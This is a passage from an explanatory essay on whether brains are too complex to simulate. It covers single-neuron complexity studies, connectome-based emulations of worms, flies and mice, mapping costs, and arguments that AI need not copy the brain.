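The simplest models of a neuron add up its inputs and fire if the total is high enough. Modellers call these point neurons because they ignore where on the cell each input arrives. A real neuron has thousands of synapses spread over branching dendrites. Signals fade as they travel towards the cell body, so distant branches can respond partly independently to their own inputs.

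NMDA receptors make these local responses more complicated. They are one of several types of receptor that respond to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger. At a neuron's resting voltage, magnesium ions block the receptor's channel, so glutamate alone has little effect. If nearby synapses have already raised the voltage of the branch, the block loosens and current flows in. That current raises the voltage further and unblocks more channels, and the branch may produce a local pulse called an NMDA spike. A synapse can therefore have a much larger effect when its neighbours are active, which a point neuron cannot reproduce because it only adds its inputs.

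### Copying a simulated neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London started with an existing computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, the brain's outer sheet. The model divides the cell into small compartments and solves equations for the electric currents in each one, with 12 kinds of ion channel in every compartment of the dendrites. The researchers sent random spikes to the model's synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes, millisecond by millisecond. They then trained artificial networks to predict from the recent input whether the simulated cell was about to fire. They took the size of the network needed as a measure of the cell's complexity.

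The researchers tested the network's predictions using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network assigns a higher chance of a spike to a randomly chosen millisecond that has one than to a randomly chosen millisecond that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Plain accuracy would be a poor test because a cell that fires once a second is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a program that always predicted silence would be right 99.9% of the time.

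For a point neuron, a network with a single hidden unit scored 0.997. For the layer 5 cell, Beniaguev and colleagues got a good fit, with a score of 0.991, only from a convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, leaving excitatory receptors that do not depend on voltage. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units could predict this cell's output just as well, so most of the extra network depth had been needed because of the NMDA receptors. Even without them, the cell was more complex than a point neuron, since a single hidden unit was not enough to predict its output.

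Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons. London warned the magazine that the number of layers has no obvious relation to complexity. Nor does the result mean that a biological neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. Beniaguev and colleagues described their measure as an upper bound, because their training might have missed a much smaller network.

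*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller network that matched the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. The model keeps a small set of internal values that fade at different rates, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. A second version, which adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite before processing them further, needed only about 8,000 parameters.

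The smaller version works well only if the modeller groups synapses that are neighbours on the dendrite. A conventional point neuron with 1,280 parameters scored just 0.912 on the same task. Much of the cell's apparent complexity was therefore due to an unsuitable network, but some of it was real. *Bounds on the computational complexity of neurons due to dendritic morphology* (Agrawal and Buice, 2025) likewise places neurons between a simple threshold unit and a large deep network in complexity.

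### Human and rat neurons

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, adapted the method to compare species. The journal *PNAS* published their study in July 2026. They built models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons from several layers of the cortex, using the shapes of real cells. For each model they simulated 12,000 stretches of activity, each ten seconds long, and adjusted the inputs so that every cell fired about once a second. Instead of looking for a network large enough to copy each cell, they gave every cell the same three-layer network and measured how far it fell short. They converted the score into a Functional Complexity Index (FCI):

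$$\text{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)}{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-0.9)\big)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big).$$

A cell that the network predicts with an AUC of 0.999 gets an index of 0, and one with an AUC of 0.9 gets an index of 1.

The human neurons averaged 0.3803 and the rat neurons 0.2244. The two groups did not overlap. In the published values on Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the lowest human figure is 0.3146 and the highest rat figure is 0.2510.

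The human average is about 70% higher, but this does not mean a human neuron is 70% more complex, because the index is logarithmic and depends on the network used to measure it. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for human cells and 0.997 for rat cells. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, the network would rank the one without a spike as more likely to contain one about 6 times in 1,000 for a human cell and 3 times for a rat cell. Aizenbud and colleagues report that the order of the cells stayed nearly the same when they tested some of them with two-layer and seven-layer networks, so the ranking is more reliable than the index values.

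Synapses accounted for much of the difference. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank, although the human cells still scored higher on average. Human synapses in the models carry stronger currents, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. The models calculate the unblocked fraction of the NMDA current at voltage *V*, in millivolts, as

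$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma V}/3.57},$$

where γ sets the steepness. If γ is 0.06, raising the voltage from −70 to −20 millivolts increases the current's unblocked fraction about tenfold, from 5% to 52%. If γ is 0.08, the same change increases it about 32-fold, from 1.3% to 42%.

Aizenbud and colleagues attribute the effect of human synapses mainly to this steeper response. But their own tests suggest that the effect also depends on the stronger currents. Cells with rat synapses but the human value of γ scored only slightly higher than cells with ordinary rat synapses, and so did cells with human synapses but the rat value of γ.

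The shape of the cell mattered too. The total surface area of the dendrites accounted for 74% of the variation in the index, and the number of branches between forks for only 29%. Together with area, a long branch between forks predicted a higher score, as did a dendrite with more of its length in such branches and less in the trunks and tips. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest that this arrangement lets parts of the tree work more independently.

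Part of the effect may simply come from longer dendrites. The models have one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so a cell with longer dendrites has more inputs. The review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives average total dendrite lengths of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, and 5.5 millimetres for the same cells in rodents.

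The more detailed claims about shape are based on only 24 cells. Aizenbud and colleagues measured 58 features and report that 23 of them together explain the index completely. This is unsurprising, because 23 features and a constant can normally fit any 24 numbers exactly.

The experiment compared only two species and did not measure intelligence, though Hebrew University's press release about the study, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), suggests in its full title that the secret of human intelligence may lie in the power of a single brain cell. Cortical neurons in other mammals also have large dendritic trees, as *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by members of the same research group (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025), points out.

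### A copy of a model

In all these experiments, the network learned to imitate another computer model. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at University College London, raised this point with Quanta Magazine. Nobody can yet record everything that goes into and comes out of a living neuron, so real cells may be more complex than the models. Aizenbud and colleagues, for example, left voltage-sensitive sodium and calcium channels out of the dendrites because well-tested models of them are rare. They also did not model learning in the synapses.

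Recordings from human tissue support the view that dendrites do more than add up their inputs. Shapira and colleagues describe an experiment in which Albert Gidon and others recorded from the cell body and a dendrite of the same human neuron. They found calcium pulses in the dendrite that were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when it was stronger. In a model based on these recordings, a dendrite could respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. Logicians call this operation "exclusive or", and one point neuron cannot perform it.

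Other evidence suggests that the models may exaggerate what dendrites normally do. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review by Makarov, Pagkalos and Poirazi (2023), reports that pulses confined to one part of the dendritic tree are much rarer in living animals than earlier work suggested. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether all human neurons produce NMDA spikes. The random inputs in the simulations may also produce behaviour that a cell seldom shows when it receives the more orderly signals of a working brain.

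### One network for every neuron

A rough calculation shows what these results could mean for a whole brain. Suppose a computer runs a separate copying network for each of 86 billion neurons, updates it every millisecond, and uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition per update. With 10 million parameters per neuron, the total is

$$(8.6 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^7 \times 2 \times 1000 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

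This is close to Dettmers's estimate and over a million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith favoured. But the total falls sharply with the smaller networks of Spieler and colleagues:

| Network copying each neuron | Parameters | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| Leaky memory model | about 53,000 | 9 × 10^18 |
| Leaky memory model with branches | about 8,000 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

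The first total is more than 600 times the theoretical peak of the LineShine supercomputer, and the last is about half that peak. The simulated cell was the same in each case, so the thousandfold drop came entirely from choosing a better network.

The calculation treats all neurons as layer 5 pyramidal cells from a rat. This underestimates the complexity of some human cells but greatly overestimates that of most of the brain's neurons, which are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum with only about four short dendrites each. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons would cut each total by about four-fifths. The calculation also leaves out learning, slow chemical signals and the computation needed to send messages between neurons, any of which could raise the total.

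### Copying a part and doing its job

Even an accurate total would measure the computation needed to copy neurons, which may be much greater than the computation needed to do what neurons do. To predict the exact currents in a transistor, for example, engineers solve equations for electric fields and moving charges at thousands of points in the silicon. Someone could train a network on the results and give the transistor a complexity index of its own. Yet in a digital chip, a transistor only has to let current through or block it. The simulator that Jonas and Kording used to run *Donkey Kong* treated transistors as switches, and a full simulation of the silicon would have produced the same game with vastly more computation.

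Sceptics have a good answer in Chirimuuta's argument that evolution, unlike a chip designer, would have used a part's extra properties. Neurons may therefore have more complicated functions than transistors.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) offers some evidence that a single neuron could perform complex computations. Its method uses a trained network as a stand-in for a detailed model of a rat layer 5 neuron to work out how to adjust the model's synapses. After training, the simulated cell classified images and sounds much better than point neurons did. It also solved ten-bit parity, which means telling whether ten binary digits contain an odd or even number of ones. Removing the NMDA mechanisms or simplifying the dendrites made the cell perform much worse.

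A neuron's complexity can therefore help it compute something useful, at least in a model where an algorithm has set the synapses. It's unknown whether neurons in a brain learn to do anything similar. Parity also shows how little hardware such a computation can need in another form, since nine simple logic gates can compute it for ten digits.

Spieler and colleagues also tested their neuron model on ordinary machine-learning problems. In one, a program receives a picture one pixel at a time and must classify whether a path connects two dots. A single leaky memory unit was right 77% of the time, while a standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, failed to learn the task. However, two larger networks designed for long sequences scored 88% and 98% without imitating a neuron.

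### Networks of simplified neurons

Researchers can test more directly whether the detail inside neurons matters to a circuit by modelling the circuit twice, once with detailed neurons and once with simple ones. Anton Arkhipov and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Brain Science did this in the 2018 study that Chirimuuta cites. They modelled 45,000 neurons from layer 4 of a mouse's visual cortex, 10,000 of them in biophysical detail, and compared the model's responses to images with recordings from live mice. They then replaced the detailed cells with simpler point neurons. The simplified model still performed satisfactorily on many measurements, though it matched the recordings less closely. The rules for connecting neurons were critical to the model's success.

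In 2020 Yazan Billeh and colleagues, also at the Allen Institute, extended the comparison to all the layers of the mouse's visual cortex, with about 230,000 neurons. They gave the detailed and the point-neuron versions identical connections. For the questions they studied, the two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates.

These results count against the idea that a useful model of cortex must copy every dendrite. They don't show that point neurons are enough for thought, because a model can reproduce average firing rates and still get the content of the signals wrong. Neither team tested whether its circuit could learn, and dendrites may matter most for learning. Makarov and colleagues describe modelling work in which active dendrites, combined with the ability to rewire synapses, increased a neuron's storage capacity about tenfold. If extra storage is the main benefit, a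 machine might achieve the same with more simple units. Adding units would not help if dendrites also allow a kind of learning that no number of simple units can match, but no experiment has yet identified one.

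## Attempts to reproduce whole nervous systems

The most direct way to test the premise that the brain is too complex to simulate is to model an entire nervous system and compare the model with the animal. Biologists have been trying this with the roundworm *C. elegans* since the 1990s, and others have since tried it with flies, rodents and people. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, including the worm's. Whether this supports the premise depends on why the attempts have fallen short.

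Zanichelli and colleagues divide the task into three capabilities: recording what the neurons do while the animal is alive, mapping its wiring after it has died, and building a model from the results, preferably one that controls a body. The recordings supply information that the wiring lacks, and researchers also need them to test the finished model.

Recording neural activity is the hardest of the three to scale up. Nobody has captured the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The nearest attempts cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons. Both used neurons engineered to glow when calcium enters them, which happens when they are active. Microscopes usually record this glow at only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to show single spikes, and most recordings last minutes or hours.

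### A worm with 300 neurons

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* after 15 years of work. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly from one cell to another.

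Forty years later, models reproduce only a little of what a worm does. OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011, has built a simulated worm that crawls, but the neurons driving its body receive no sensory feedback. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, adds this feedback, and its worm zigzags realistically towards an attractive chemical. It contains 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons and has no other behaviours. A real worm also looks for a comfortable temperature, learns to avoid smells that have come with harm, and sleeps.

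The main problem is that a wiring diagram omits the strength of the connections. An electron microscope shows where two dead cells touched and how many synapses they shared. It does not show how much current each synapse passed, how long the signal took, or how readily the receiving cell responded, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

The builders of BAAIWorm searched for connection strengths that made their model's activity resemble recordings from real worms. But different sets of strengths can produce the same recording. Suppose neurons A and B both excite neuron C and always fire together. Strengths of 3 and 1 would then have the same effect on C as strengths of 2 and 2. Researchers would have to activate A without B to tell which pair is right.

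In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the route that the wiring suggested. One reason is that worm neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells with which they share no synapse. The worm has more than 300 of these, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them. Up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so a model that combines one worm's wiring with another's activity may not accurately represent either worm.

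Another team, led by Quilee Simeon, ignored the wiring and trained artificial networks to predict a worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 worms. The predictions were good for about 20 time steps of 0.7 seconds each. Every doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of 1.57. If predicting nine times as far ahead requires an error nine times smaller, the number of doublings needed is

$$\frac{\ln 9}{\ln 1.57} \approx 4.9,$$

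which means about 30 times as much data, or roughly 8,400 worms. The trend may not continue that far, and these networks predict activity without modelling the worm's senses or behaviour. But recording 8,400 worms is a job that a well-funded laboratory could do.

The worm illustrates the complexity brake, since biologists who had its complete wiring diagram then discovered how much more data they needed to simulate it. But this is weak evidence that the worm cannot be simulated, because nobody has yet collected the missing measurements.

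### A wiring diagram for the fly

In September 2026 a large consortium published the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map so far. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron, compared with about 11 hours in 2018. Most of the saving comes from software that traces the cells automatically and leaves people to correct its mistakes.

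Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes a map of the fly's brain, the optic lobes behind its eyes, and its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. With this map, researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

An earlier map of a female's brain had already led to a surprisingly successful model. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated about 127,000 of its cells as point neurons with identical properties. For a connection made of *n* synapses, they set the strength to

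$$w = \pm\, n \times 0.275\ \text{mV},$$

with a plus sign if the sending neuron's chemical messenger is one that excites other cells and a minus sign if it inhibits them. A connection of 20 synapses is therefore exactly twice as strong as one of 10, whichever cells it joins. The value 0.275 was the only number they adjusted. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors would also activate the neuron that extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through.

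This is a very crude way to fill in the missing strengths, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model matched 91% of 164 experimental results. Most of these concerned feeding and antenna cleaning, two simple behaviours with well-studied circuits. For such circuits, at least, a modeller can leave out nearly everything inside the neuron.

### The Eon demonstration

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to a slice of banana, stops on the way to brush dust from its antennae, and then eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company claimed it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body.

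Eon's technical description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims. The virtual fly's brain is the model that Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, published in 2024. Every 15 milliseconds, a program converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in particular sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. The program turns that activity into simple instructions, such as to go faster or turn left. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, then control the legs.

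Eon Systems' simulated fly uses only a handful of more than 1,000 descending neurons to control its body, and engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects it. The company compares this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals. The comparison is fair, but it means the brain model does not produce the coordination of the six legs, which is the most lifelike thing in the video. The model has a visual system, but it hardly affects what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

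Shiu also helped write the definitions that Zanichelli and colleagues use, and his fly falls well short of what they call a minimal brain emulation. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that it was fair to say the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx* (2026), a deliberately absurd experiment in which they connected a model of the worm's nervous system to the body of a fly. The model's neurons received sensory signals from the fly's body. The researchers put an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained the network by trial and error to make the body move like a real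 fly. The journal *eLife* published a reviewed version of the paper in August.

The result walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless". It works because the worm's neurons need only produce varied activity that changes with what the body is doing, and the network can be trained to turn that activity into steps. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons contain enough randomness for this.

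A realistic walk is not evidence that the brain model works like the animal's brain. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus made this point about Eon's fly, saying that any random network might walk if someone connected it to that body in the same way.

The release of the male fly's map in September prompted many similar demonstrations by amateurs, in which fly brains apparently played *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The *Beat Saber* player had trained on a single song, could not play others, and made little use of its visual input. In other projects, either a flexible program added to the connectome learned the task, or training changed the connectome's own weights, making the fly's wiring irrelevant.

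The sphinx moves like a fly without anything resembling a fly's brain, so lifelike behaviour does not always require a faithful copy of the biology. This is also evidence against the sceptics' necessity premise, but it is weak because walking is far simpler than human thought and the training relied on the movements of real flies.

### A fly without training

Cowley suggested testing whether a connectome contributes anything by replacing it with a randomly connected one and seeing if the behaviour persists. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated the brain and nerve cord of a female fly with Shiu's settings, without training any part of the model. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and another turned the activity of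 certain neurons into movement of a virtual body.

They then shuffled the wiring, changing which neurons were joined but keeping the number of connections each neuron had and whether those connections were excitatory or inhibitory. They also tried removing the mushroom body, a region flies use to learn about smells. Each fly had to find 32 odour sources spread over nine walled arenas.

| Version of the fly | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
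|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

Unlike in the sphinx, the real wiring matters a great deal here, but its contribution is narrower than the table suggests. One of the hand-written rules compares the smell on the left with the smell on the right and sets the direction of the turn. The connectome supplies a number for how attractive the smell is, and the rule multiplies the turn by it. That number was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring. In a simpler arena with three sources, Minnick and colleagues set the number to 1.44 by hand. With that setting, the fly without a mushroom body found all three sources every time, and the fly with shuffled wiring found 2.55 on average. For this task, the real wiring mainly made the fly approach the smell.

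Tests without the body better show what a connectome can do alone. The researchers activated 15 pathways with known functions. Seven behaved as they should, and stopped doing so when the researchers shuffled the wiring. Four failed, and the other four worked only in part or with help. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of the synapses on its target.

One of the partial failures was the fly's emergency take-off. In a living fly, the neuron that triggers it excites the jump muscle's motor neuron mostly through gap junctions, which are electrical connections that the map leaves out. In the simulation, the 13 chemical synapses between the two neurons were too weak to have any effect. The pathway worked once the researchers added the electrical connection by hand.

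The model's sense of smell failed in a different way. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the neurons called Kenyon cells respond to a given odour, so different odours activate different cells. In the model, 68% responded to almost anything and kept firing after the odour had gone. To get close to the real figure, Minnick and colleagues had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of the strength implied by the synapse count. With the same correction, the simulated fly learned to avoid an odour only when it was paired with a simulated punishment. Previously, the punishment had taught the fly to avoid an odour even if that odour had been absent at the time.

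Simulating the fly has therefore been a partial success. Wiring and a rough guess at synaptic strength are enough to reproduce some reflexes, and where they fall short, the researchers can often name the missing measurement. That is encouraging for people who want to simulate brains, although a person has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The best-known attempts to simulate a mammal's brain started before anyone had mapped a fly's brain. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build a detailed computer model of rodent cortex. In a 2009 TED talk he said scientists could build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose to fund his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

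In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and management, and threatening to boycott it. After mediation, the project replaced its leadership and shifted its focus to shared data, brain atlases and computing tools. It ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million. It left behind a research platform called EBRAINS but did not produce a simulated human brain.

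Blue Brain ran until 2024. Its largest recent model represents 36 cubic millimetres of a rat's cortex and contains 14.2 billion synapses and 4.2 million neurons, about a twenty-thousandth of the number of neurons in a human brain. The simulated neurons are very detailed, with many compartments and several kinds of ion channel, but the team had no map of how real ones connect. It filled the space with computer-generated cells, placed synapses where their branches came close together, and removed synapses until their density matched measurements.

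Zanichelli and colleagues discuss the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's objection that this produces a brain whose connections are realistic only statistically. Real neurons may connect according to rules other than closeness. The model's spontaneous activity was comparable to a living rat's, and it reproduced some experiments in which biologists silenced neurons with light. As with the worm, however, other combinations of settings might have matched the same results.

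Markram's forecast was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust the next person who promises a simulated human brain in ten years. It is weaker evidence about whether the goal is possible. The Human Brain Project gave up on building a complete human simulation long before its funding ended, and both projects had to guess at wiring that nobody could yet measure.

Measurements of mouse brains have since become much better. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched films, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues used recordings from mouse visual cortex to train an artificial network that predicts how individual neurons will respond to films the mouse has never seen. They did not need the wiring map. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions,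 the network is a simulation rather than an emulation, and it covers only a small part of what a mouse's brain does.

### Simulations the size of a human brain

Several teams have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, most recently Feng and colleagues on the LineShine supercomputer. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, the Digital Twin Brain, built by Lu and colleagues. It ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, with 47.8 trillion synapses, at most half as many as a real brain has. Simulating one second of brain activity took one to two minutes.

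The wiring came from brain scans, which divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding about two million neurons on average. The scans estimate how strongly one cube is connected to another but don't show which neurons are connected, so the model assigns individual connections probabilistically. The model is the size of a human brain, but it doesn't contain anyone's memories or skills.

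Lu and colleagues adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures. Across the cortex, its activity had a correlation of 0.75 with those scans, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because they had tuned the model to such scans, this is less impressive than it sounds. The scans also average over so many neurons that a model can match them without simulating any individual neuron correctly.

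These simulations do show that computers can handle the number of neurons if each one is simple. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short research summary by Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes that the main barrier is now the shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. However, memory and communication between processors still limit models of mammal brains.

Researchers are still starting projects of this kind. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data to be collected over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or would be useful.

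### What a map would cost

After adjusting for inflation, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent maps of young zebrafish cost about $100. At the second price, the totals for a mouse and a human would be

$$7 \times 10^7 \times \$100 = \$7\ \text{billion} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8.6 \times 10^{10} \times \$100 = \$8.6\ \text{trillion}.$$

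Even these figures are probably too low, because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* uses much smaller budgets of $1 billion for a mouse and $100 billion for a human, or about $14 and $1.20 per neuron. The summary projects a price of around $1 per neuron by 2030. That would be a hundredfold fall in about five years, whereas the fall from $16,500 to $100 took nearly four decades. People checking for errors have accounted for more than 95% of the cost of mapping mouse tissue with electron microscopes, so software that did all the checking for free would cut the cost only about twentyfold. The rest of the hundredfold fall would have to come from cheaper microscopy.

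The largest sample of human brain that anyone has mapped in this detail gives a sense of the distance. It is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and takes up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. Experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and had finished 104 of about 16,000 cells when they released the data. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take

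$$\frac{8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 3.5\ \text{hours}}{2{,}000\ \text{hours a year}} \approx 150\ \text{million years}$$

of one person's work. A human map is therefore out of reach with present methods. At $100 billion it would cost about as much as the International Space Station, which governments did pay for, but they would be buying a wiring diagram and not a working brain.

### Not yet, too costly or never

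No one has yet emulated a whole nervous system, even a worm's. Emulating a human brain would be too expensive today, and that may or may not remain true. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Its summary is partly an appeal to funders, and the field has a history of missed dates. But the field has been small so far, so its slow progress is weak evidence that the task is impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

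The best support for the claim that a human brain can never be simulated comes from the physical limits on recording neurons. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes reach deeper, but surgeons have recorded only about 100 neurons at once with a single probe in a human patient. Zanichelli and colleagues, who are sympathetic to brain simulation, describe recording every neuron in a human brain as "permanently out of reach". This fits Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody will ever obtain the measurements needed to model the brain.

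Mapping doesn't have the same limit, because dead tissue doesn't move and a laboratory can take as long as it needs to map it, or divide it among many microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning from small animals how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine what it does, then using that knowledge to infer the behaviour of human neurons from a map alone. If this works, nobody will need to record the activity of a whole living human brain.

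Nobody knows whether a whole nervous system can be reproduced. Minnick and colleagues came close to the right result for some of the fly's circuits by counting synapses, but were far off for others. The obvious next step is to map the wiring and molecules of individual worms or flies, record the activity of the same animals, and test whether a model trained on some of them can predict another's activity from its map. If such models kept failing even with complete data, sceptics would have much stronger evidence. If they succeeded, sceptics would have to identify a difference between a human brain and a fly's that makes the human brain too complex to simulate.

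## Flight, evolution and whether intelligence must copy the brain

Even if nobody ever emulates a human brain, the argument from complexity fails unless simulating a brain is the only way to build a machine that matches people. Critics of this necessity premise usually point out that aeroplanes fly without copying birds.

### Five routes to superintelligence

Whole brain emulation is only one of five routes to superintelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary, the others are artificial intelligence, biological enhancement of human thinking, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* reports that Bostrom thinks interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence, biological enhancement alone might produce a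 weak form of it, and AI and emulation could each produce full superintelligence.

There is also more than one way to build AI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom describes programmers who borrow some of the brain's principles without "the messy biological details", and others who work from mathematics with little or no biology. Others might rely on large amounts of computing power, for example to evolve programs through random variation and selection. He cites a mathematical model called AIXI, which would be superintelligent if it had enough computing power. No physical computer could supply that much, so AIXI shows only that superintelligence can be defined without mentioning brains.

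In a survey, Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked AI researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose several. No respondents from the 100 most cited authors in the field chose whole brain emulation, but 46% of respondents who had attended AGI conferences did.

Humans are evidence that a physical process can produce human-level intelligence, but not that it does so easily. Bostrom warns that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere. He also roughly calculates that rerunning evolution on a computer would take more computing power than seems likely to be available for about a century.

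### Why the brain would be complicated anyway

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), argues that the brain's complexity is "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, will be difficult to build. He asks readers to suppose that building it is easy, and that a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough. He concludes that human brains would look no simpler in that case.

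A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even more dangerous, so natural selection would favour intricate ways of getting the same abilities from a smaller brain. A childhood ten times as long would expose children to predators and accidents for longer, so selection would favour instincts that reduce the need to learn. Evolution can accumulate many such refinements because it acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations. An intelligent animal without built-in drives might not reproduce, so some of the brain's complexity may serve to make people want food, sex and company, and contribute little to their intelligence.

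Bayes' rule shows why this matters. Let "hard" and "easy" describe the task of building AI, and "complex" the brain we observe:

$$\frac{P(\text{hard}\mid\text{complex})}{P(\text{easy}\mid\text{complex})} = \frac{P(\text{complex}\mid\text{hard})}{P(\text{complex}\mid\text{easy})} \times \frac{P(\text{hard})}{P(\text{easy})}.$$

Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that the brain is 99% likely to be complex if AI is hard and 95% likely to be complex if AI is easy. The ratio of those two likelihoods is 1.04, so learning that the brain is complex raises their probability that AI is hard from 50% to only 51%.

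Chirimuuta also starts from evolution's tendency to save resources, but concludes that the brain's chemical details contribute to how it functions. She and Kokotajlo could both be right, since a detail might be essential to a brain that runs on 20 watts and unnecessary in a data centre. Kokotajlo's argument removes a reason for pessimism, but gives no reason to believe that a large, simple network would be enough. He assumes this only to see what would follow.

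### Engines and the date of the first flight

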